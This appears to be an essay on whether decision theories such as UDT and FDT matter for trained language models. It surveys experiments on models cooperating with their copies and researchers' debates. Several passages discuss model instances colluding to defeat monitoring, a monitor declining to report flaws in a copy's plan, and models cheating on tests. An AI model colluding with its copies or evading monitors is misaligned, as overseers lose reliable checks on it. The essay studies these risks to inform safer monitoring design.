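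### Which explanation is right?

A model might cooperate with its copies because it reasons that their choices are correlated with its own, because it is nice to everyone, because it favours its own kind, or because it has read that identical players should cooperate. Which explanation is right affects when the model will cooperate, including in situations where cooperation is unwelcome, such as when developers use one copy to check another.

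Two cases would separate most of them. In the first, the other player is a copy of the model, but a coin toss will decide the copy's move. In the second, the other player is an unrelated model whose choices have nearly always matched the model's own. In both cases, each model has instructions to maximize its own points.

| Reason for cooperating | Copy whose move a coin decides | Unrelated model that nearly always matches |
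|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Defects | Cooperates |
| Niceness | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| In-group preference | Cooperates | Defects |
| Imitation of text | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

Cuhel and colleagues' correlated stranger resembles the right-hand case, and their result supports correlation over in-group preference. The coin toss is still needed to rule out a subtler in-group preference, in which a model cares about other players in proportion to how similarly they think. In Kundu and colleagues' main game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. A model that values its partner's points at a fraction *s* of its own will therefore cooperate when 2*s* is greater than 1, which means *s* is above 50%. In the versions with larger benefits, it would start cooperating at 20% and 10%. Reasoning from correlation gives the same thresholds, so changing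 the payoffs can't distinguish the two explanations. Models rarely mention their partner's welfare in the transcripts, which is evidence that they aren't cooperating out of care for similar players, though their stated reasoning may not be what drives their choices.

Imitation requires a different test. A model that has learned to associate similarity with cooperation will probably cooperate at high similarity scores even when defecting has the higher expected payoff. Kundu and colleagues only lowered the threshold for cooperation, but a test for imitation could raise it. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 10, mutual defection pays 9, and a lone defector gets 19 while its partner gets nothing. The threshold is then 90%. At a similarity of 80%, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 if a partner who doesn't match defects, and defecting is worth 9. A model that calculates will defect at 80% and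 cooperate at 95%, while one that relies on the learned association will cooperate at both. The game should also have an unfamiliar story, since Kimi recognized the prisoner's dilemma even when it was disguised with market stalls and haiku.

Kundu and colleagues chose mostly inexpensive models, so their results don't show whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act on the FDT they endorse. Testing these two models on the right-hand case in the table would be informative. FDT recommends cooperating there only if the players' choices match because they reason alike, while EDT doesn't require the match to have that cause.

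## Is the theory still relevant now that advanced AI is trained rather than designed?

Hardly anyone now expects developers to write UDT or FDT into an advanced AI, but researchers still disagree about whether the theories matter. Sceptics think the theories have little to do with trained systems. Others value them as an account of agency, as a forecast of how capable models will eventually make decisions, or as a way of talking about many copies of one model. Wei Dai, who invented UDT, thinks it is unfinished and may be taking the wrong approach. He also thinks AI companies should worry about this more openly.

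### Does it help anyone understand a trained system?

Bensinger's 2018 *Comment on decision theory* described the subject as a cluster of confusing issues that point to holes in our best understanding of good reasoning. Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, wrote the main sceptical reply. He said the explanation made sense to him, but he didn't plan to work on decision theory. He thought the first powerful AI systems might not resemble the good reasoners MIRI studied, and that researchers might not solve the problems before those systems arrived.

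The commenter gsastry asked what it would mean for the theory not to apply, since decision theory is supposed to be a way of understanding AI systems in general. Shah answered that UDT and logical induction "don't have much to do with understanding" AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. He was less confident about the first powerful AI systems, but expected the same to be true of them.

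Daniel Filan had the best answer to this. He pointed out that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory have a great deal to do with how people build systems like these. A theory can influence a field without appearing in anyone's code. Filan thought the real question was whether embedded agency research could be as successful as those older theories, and whether it would then be as influential. He also objected to the inference that advanced AI won't use UDT because AlphaGo doesn't. Shah agreed that he would count his prediction as false if the research succeeded and significantly influenced the first powerful systems, though that outcome would surprise him if those systems came soon.

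So far Shah has been right about influence, since developers built today's language-model agents without UDT or logical induction. His claim about *understanding* the systems has held up less well because the models were trained on text about the theory, a point that didn't come up in the exchange. FDT often appears in Mythos 5's reasoning about these problems without any prompting, so anyone who studies that reasoning needs to know what FDT is. This relevance is modest, since a false theory would have it too if it were popular in the training data.

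Shah also argued that if nobody can build powerful AI without a theory of agency, neglecting the theory now does little harm, because the theory would have to come first. The danger is that people can build powerful AI without the theory and a catastrophe follows. If that could happen soon, he thought it made more sense to work directly on the methods people were already using. He found it plausible that AI *much* more powerful than people would require a deeper understanding, and also plausible that it wouldn't. His plan was to make the first powerful systems safe with ordinary machine-learning methods, then have them help with the theory before anyone built stronger ones.

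Shah still works this way. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he described looking at what goes wrong with current models, forecasting perhaps a year ahead, and fixing the problems with fairly normal machine-learning research. He expects AI to speed up this work about as much as it speeds up work on making models more capable, because the two are similar. He takes catastrophic misalignment seriously but knows of no argument that convinces him to expect it by default. His team mostly knows what it wants to do. The hard part is doing it to Google's model Gemini without upsetting one of perhaps a hundred other requirements, and an unfinished theory of counterfactuals offers little help with that.

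The doubtful step in Shah's 2018 plan is the last one, where AI helps to complete the theory. Two copies of an AI could be as good as possible at every task with an objective test and still not know what to do about distant agents whose choices are correlated with their own. They might agree to do whatever the most reasonable decision theory recommends, but their training would not have told them which theory that is, because no objective test covers it. *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai by the research organisation Forethought, discusses whether the philosophical competence of the leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science, in which case they would be weakest at the part of the plan Shah wanted to leave to them.

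### An account of agency

Many who work on these theories reply that they want to know what agency is, and were never trying to describe AlphaGo or a language model. They expect the answer to matter most for systems far beyond today's. On one version of this view, people will inevitably give AIs increasing power, so human survival will eventually depend on building systems that stay well steered when they reflect on themselves, and studying the internals of current networks won't be enough to do that. These researchers admit that their models of agents are too simple, and say the mathematics for realistic ones doesn't exist yet.

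A critic compared agent foundations, the wider field that includes these decision theories, to string theory. The field tries to explain ordinary agency by reasoning about extreme intelligence, much as string theory tries to explain ordinary particles by reasoning about energies that nobody can reach. The critic had come to doubt that the field's idealized models were relevant, because nobody had connected them to real systems.

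One researcher answered by citing their own earlier prediction that language models, without any extra training, would do reasonably well on the kind of program-generated data that Solomonoff induction assumes. Apparently they do. Peter Bloem has also found that training a network on similar artificial data first makes it better at predicting text. These results suggest that we can learn something about trained networks from an idealized theory of prediction, but they don't support UDT's account of choice, which has no comparable success. To get one, somebody would have to use UDT to correctly predict what models do in a new kind of problem where CDT and EDT predict something else.

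Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, makes a stronger claim for this kind of research. She supports efforts to restrict dangerous AI, but argues that even very successful governance only delays the danger, so the final solution has to be technical. She also thinks it is a mistake to treat decision theory as a separate topic, because values, beliefs and decisions make sense only through what they do inside an agent, and a theory of agents has to cover all of them. A sceptic replied that once philosophical questions are translated into computer science, the answers will be formal exercises that no longer address what made people care about the questions. That objection seems weaker for decision theory than for ethics, because a program that pays a blackmailer loses the money regardless of how we describe its decision.

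MIRI no longer organizes its work around this case for the theory. In December 2020, it reported that a separate, mostly unpublished line of research begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy work and public communication over technical research because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year.

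MIRI's stated reason for this was the shortage of time, though people sometimes take it as an admission that the theory was irrelevant. Shah had also thought the theory might come too late, and he concluded that researchers should work on the systems people were building. MIRI instead called for governments to stop people from building them.

### Will capable models get there by themselves?

Even if training gives a model a poor way of making decisions, the model might later replace it. A model that can revise itself or train its successor can evaluate which policy would be best for the new version to follow. The argument from self-modification then applies to that model, regardless of who built it or how messy its network is. On this view, the theory describes how agents will tend to make decisions as they become more capable, so the fact that today's models don't implement it is not an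 objection.

gsastry offered a related comparison, between an ideal reasoner and an ideal heat engine. Shah was unsure whether such an ideal exists. Even if it does, he added, people would have to discover it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning, all before powerful AI arrived by some other route.

Agents also might not converge at all. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that we have no strong reason to expect advanced AIs to bargain in similar enough ways to make compatible demands. It points out that AIs can cooperate by reading each other's source code without following FDT or anything like it. Pressure to cooperate might therefore favor AIs with readable code without changing their decision theory.

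How UDT was discovered gives a little evidence on this point. According to Dai, Yudkowsky held back TDT to test who else could find it. He gave hints on LessWrong and asked staff at the Singularity Institute to work out his idea. None of them came close before Dai posted UDT, which combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with Dai's own ideas and some of Nesov's. Gary Drescher, who was independently looking for a theory on which one-boxing and cooperating are rational, considered several others and remained unconvinced that UDT was the right approach. Dai himself had accepted until then that two-boxing and defecting were rational.

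Capable people who knew roughly which answers they wanted still pursued several different approaches. Dai concludes that UDT became important in AI safety by a fluke. Someone who disagreed thought similar ideas would have become popular anyway once people thought seriously about digital minds and simulations. A few researchers working for a short time are a poor guide to what much more capable AIs would conclude.

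Agreement among today's models isn't good evidence of convergence either, because they were trained on the same forum posts. A model that had never seen those posts would be more informative, and such models may become easier to find. Shah told Wiblin that a few years ago people liked the idea of training models on alignment papers and LessWrong posts so that they could help with alignment research. He says developers would now rather filter this material out, so that a model doesn't learn to play a malicious AI or discover in detail how they plan to restrain it. The forecast would be more credible if a model trained on filtered text began choosing whole policies when it faced copies of itself, and less credible if strong reasoners trained this way never did.

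Researchers could also look at what models build. Suppose that on Monday a model writes the instructions for its successor, which will face Newcomb's problem twice. One predictor studied the model on Sunday, forecast what sort of successor it would build, and filled the box or left it empty accordingly. The other will study the successor on Tuesday. Both predictors are right 99% of the time, and the successor's winnings go to a cause the model cares about.

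| Theory the builder follows | Successor's choice in Sunday's game | Successor's choice in Tuesday's game | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | One box | $1,001,000 |
| EDT or FDT | One box | One box | $1,980,000 |

A CDT agent wants its successor to take one box only in Tuesday's game, because Monday's instructions can still affect that prediction. Yudkowsky called this successor Son-of-CDT. If capable models wrote instructions like these, they would be converging on Son-of-CDT rather than FDT. The test can't separate FDT from EDT, and a model may write different instructions when it knows that no successor will run.

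Different starting points matter as well, and the experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 to defect shows how to create them. One could train one copy of a model towards CDT, leave another copy alone, and give both plenty of time to reason before they write the instructions. If they still disagreed, that would be strong evidence against the forecast, which depends on reflection undoing what training happened to teach.

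### A vocabulary for many copies

The theories may be useful even if no model ends up following them. A company can run thousands of instances of one model and use some of them to check others. An instance that monitors another may be less willing to report it if it treats their choices as linked. Decision theorists have spent decades distinguishing the ways one choice can be linked to another, and people who design monitoring can use their terms.

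Before its 2026 evaluations, Anthropic had published a 2022 study in which language models wrote questions for testing other models, including new versions of Newcomb's problem. The study warned that an agent that uses EDT might avoid pointing out flaws in a plan written by another instance of itself. Both models it discussed tended to take one box. A later search for "decision theory" on Anthropic's website found only this study, and the same search on OpenAI's main site found nothing.

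Mallen's work on reward-seeking models at Redwood Research uses the vocabulary in the same way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* proposes a contest to test how easily training can change a model's views on decision theory. One team would try to build realistic multi-agent training that pushes a model towards causal decision theory, and another would try to prevent the change.

This use of decision theory is compatible with Shah's scepticism. One participant in a discussion with Dai said that decision theory had recently come up in conversations with Shah and with Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, both times in connection with instances of a model colluding to defeat monitoring. Shah also told Wiblin that, in the medium term, Google will probably argue that its internal use of Gemini is safe by pointing to "control", meaning safeguards that should work even if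 the model is misaligned. He credits Redwood with the distinction between trusted and untrusted models. If an untrusted model monitors another copy of itself, the safety argument depends partly on whether the two would cooperate.

A sceptic can reply that none of this requires UDT or FDT. EDT and ordinary probability can describe correlated choices, and a developer who wants to know whether two instances collude can test them directly. FDT's terms are also less precise than they look. A reader of the Kimi experiment who generally prefers FDT thought FDT should probably recommend defecting in those training games, even though the two players had the same weights and prompt. If people who accept FDT disagree about a case this simple, a developer who learns that a model endorses FDT still doesn't know what it will do.

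The vocabulary has still helped people design better experiments, such as the one in which Cuhel and colleagues separated loyalty to copies from reasoning about correlation. A developer who only counted how often copies cooperate would miss this difference, and it affects which models are safe to use as monitors. That is a good reason to keep the distinctions, but it doesn't show that FDT gives the right advice.

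### Dai's complaint about the laboratories

By the time Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* on 13 September 2023, he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that the situation looked "pretty far from 'humanity has got this handled.'"

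Dai doesn't use UDT to make decisions in his own life. He once turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, and when somebody connected this with FDT, he replied that he didn't endorse using FDT, UDT or any similar theory there. He said he was very confused about how to apply them in practice and relied mostly on other things, including common-sense ethics and standard game theory based on CDT. His best guess is that human choices have so little logical correlation with one another that FDT and CDT give people similar advice. That guess doesn't apply to copies of a model, which are far more alike than any two people.

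Dai complains that AI companies say almost nothing about these decision problems, even though they are building systems that may face them. When he heard that some safety researchers do discuss decision theory in private, he asked how they felt about their "top bosses" seeming unaware of the problem or unconcerned by it. He has compared building aligned AI without professional philosophers to building a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. The only exception he knew of was Amanda Askell of Anthropic. He thinks the real situation is worse, because engineers can at least learn settled physics, while alignment researchers have no settled ethics or metaphilosophy to learn.

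Dai can see why a company might hesitate to bring in philosophers. He says that professional oversight in bioethics led to a ban, during the COVID pandemic, on trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers. He takes this as a sign that civilization isn't ready for advanced AI, and says it doesn't entitle companies to rely on their own philosophical opinions.

However, Dai isn't asking for decision theory to regain its old position. He has listed several beliefs that he thinks Yudkowsky passed on to the field and that still do harm. One is that decision theory is the most important open philosophical problem in AI safety because metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, is already solved. Dai says he argued against this less than he should have, partly because it made his own work seem important.

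One reader thought that commitment races and blackmail by distant agents were exotic dangers compared with an AI takeover, and that an AI able to modify itself might well solve them before anyone could exploit it. The first point is strong, because a company that can't yet stop its models from cheating on tests has more urgent problems to fix. The second assumes that the AI would recognize the flaw in its decision theory, but in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself doesn't recognize it.

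People made reasonable decisions long before anyone formalized expected utility, but they didn't have to deal with copies of themselves or with opponents who could read their source code.

In the Forethought interview, Dai discusses "illegible problems", his term for crucial issues that almost nobody is aware of. Commitment races probably still fit that description, but collusion between copies no longer does, now that Anthropic writes about it.

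### Who works on these questions in 2026

Since MIRI changed direction, the research has been spread across several small groups, and much of it concerns bargaining and measurement. Demski has continued to work on how agents can trust their future selves. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, by Conitzer and Oesterheld at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out a plan for a game theory of highly advanced AI agents, aimed at getting them to cooperate. They start from the game theory economists use and ask what changes when the players are programs. This makes their work easier to connect with existing research than a new theory of rationality would be.

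The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, studies commitments between AIs. A commitment such as "I'll cooperate if and only if you have committed to this same strategy" can make cooperation safe, but commitments can also make conflict worse. In CLR's example, each of two AIs can bind its successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may bind their successors before finding out that the demands add up to 120%.

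Under its agenda, CLR looks for "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to a conflict that leave every party at least as well off however they would otherwise have behaved. Suppose the clash over the resource would destroy all of it. The two AIs could agree beforehand to make the same demands they would have made anyway, but replace the clash with a procedure that leaves each of them 20%. If their demands were compatible, nothing would change. Otherwise, each would get 20% instead of nothing. Keeping the demands the same is difficult, because a milder penalty for clashing gives each side a reason to demand more. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* calls existing proposals for limiting such conflicts promising, but says they still have problems with incentives and with making commitments credible.

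### What was the research for?

Several of these disputes are about facts that people could find out, such as whether copies of a model will collude, whether reflection leads different models to the same theory, and whether AI can do philosophy well enough to finish the work. Shah and Bensinger also disagreed less than it might seem, since much of their disagreement came from different expectations about what the first powerful systems would be like and how soon they would arrive.

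Other disputes are about what a decision theory is supposed to do. In a 2019 discussion of MIRI's work, one participant sympathetic to CDT said he wouldn't build an AI that consistently acted on it, and that he knew other defenders of CDT who felt the same way. This is consistent with CDT, under which a designer should build whatever will have the best effects, usually a machine that takes one box. He concluded that AI researchers don't urgently need to know which theory of rationality is true, since CDT and UDT mostly recommend building the same machine.

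Bensinger replied that what makes a decision good is the same in a brain as in a computer, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator. He added that the question would become practical for people too if someone learned to run human minds on computers, because a philosopher who defends defecting could then face an actual copy of themselves. Paul Christiano thought much of the disagreement was about which question to ask, and that philosophers and AI researchers might accept each other's answers once they had separated the questions.

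No experiment on language models can settle whether the theory is still relevant, because how to interpret the results depends on the theory's purpose. If it is meant to describe how models behave, models that behave differently count against it. If it is meant as a standard for good decisions, their behavior doesn't count against it, just as a child's wrong sums don't count against arithmetic. But we can mark the sums because arithmetic determines the right answers exactly. FDT won't do that for decisions in general until someone defines logical counterfactuals.
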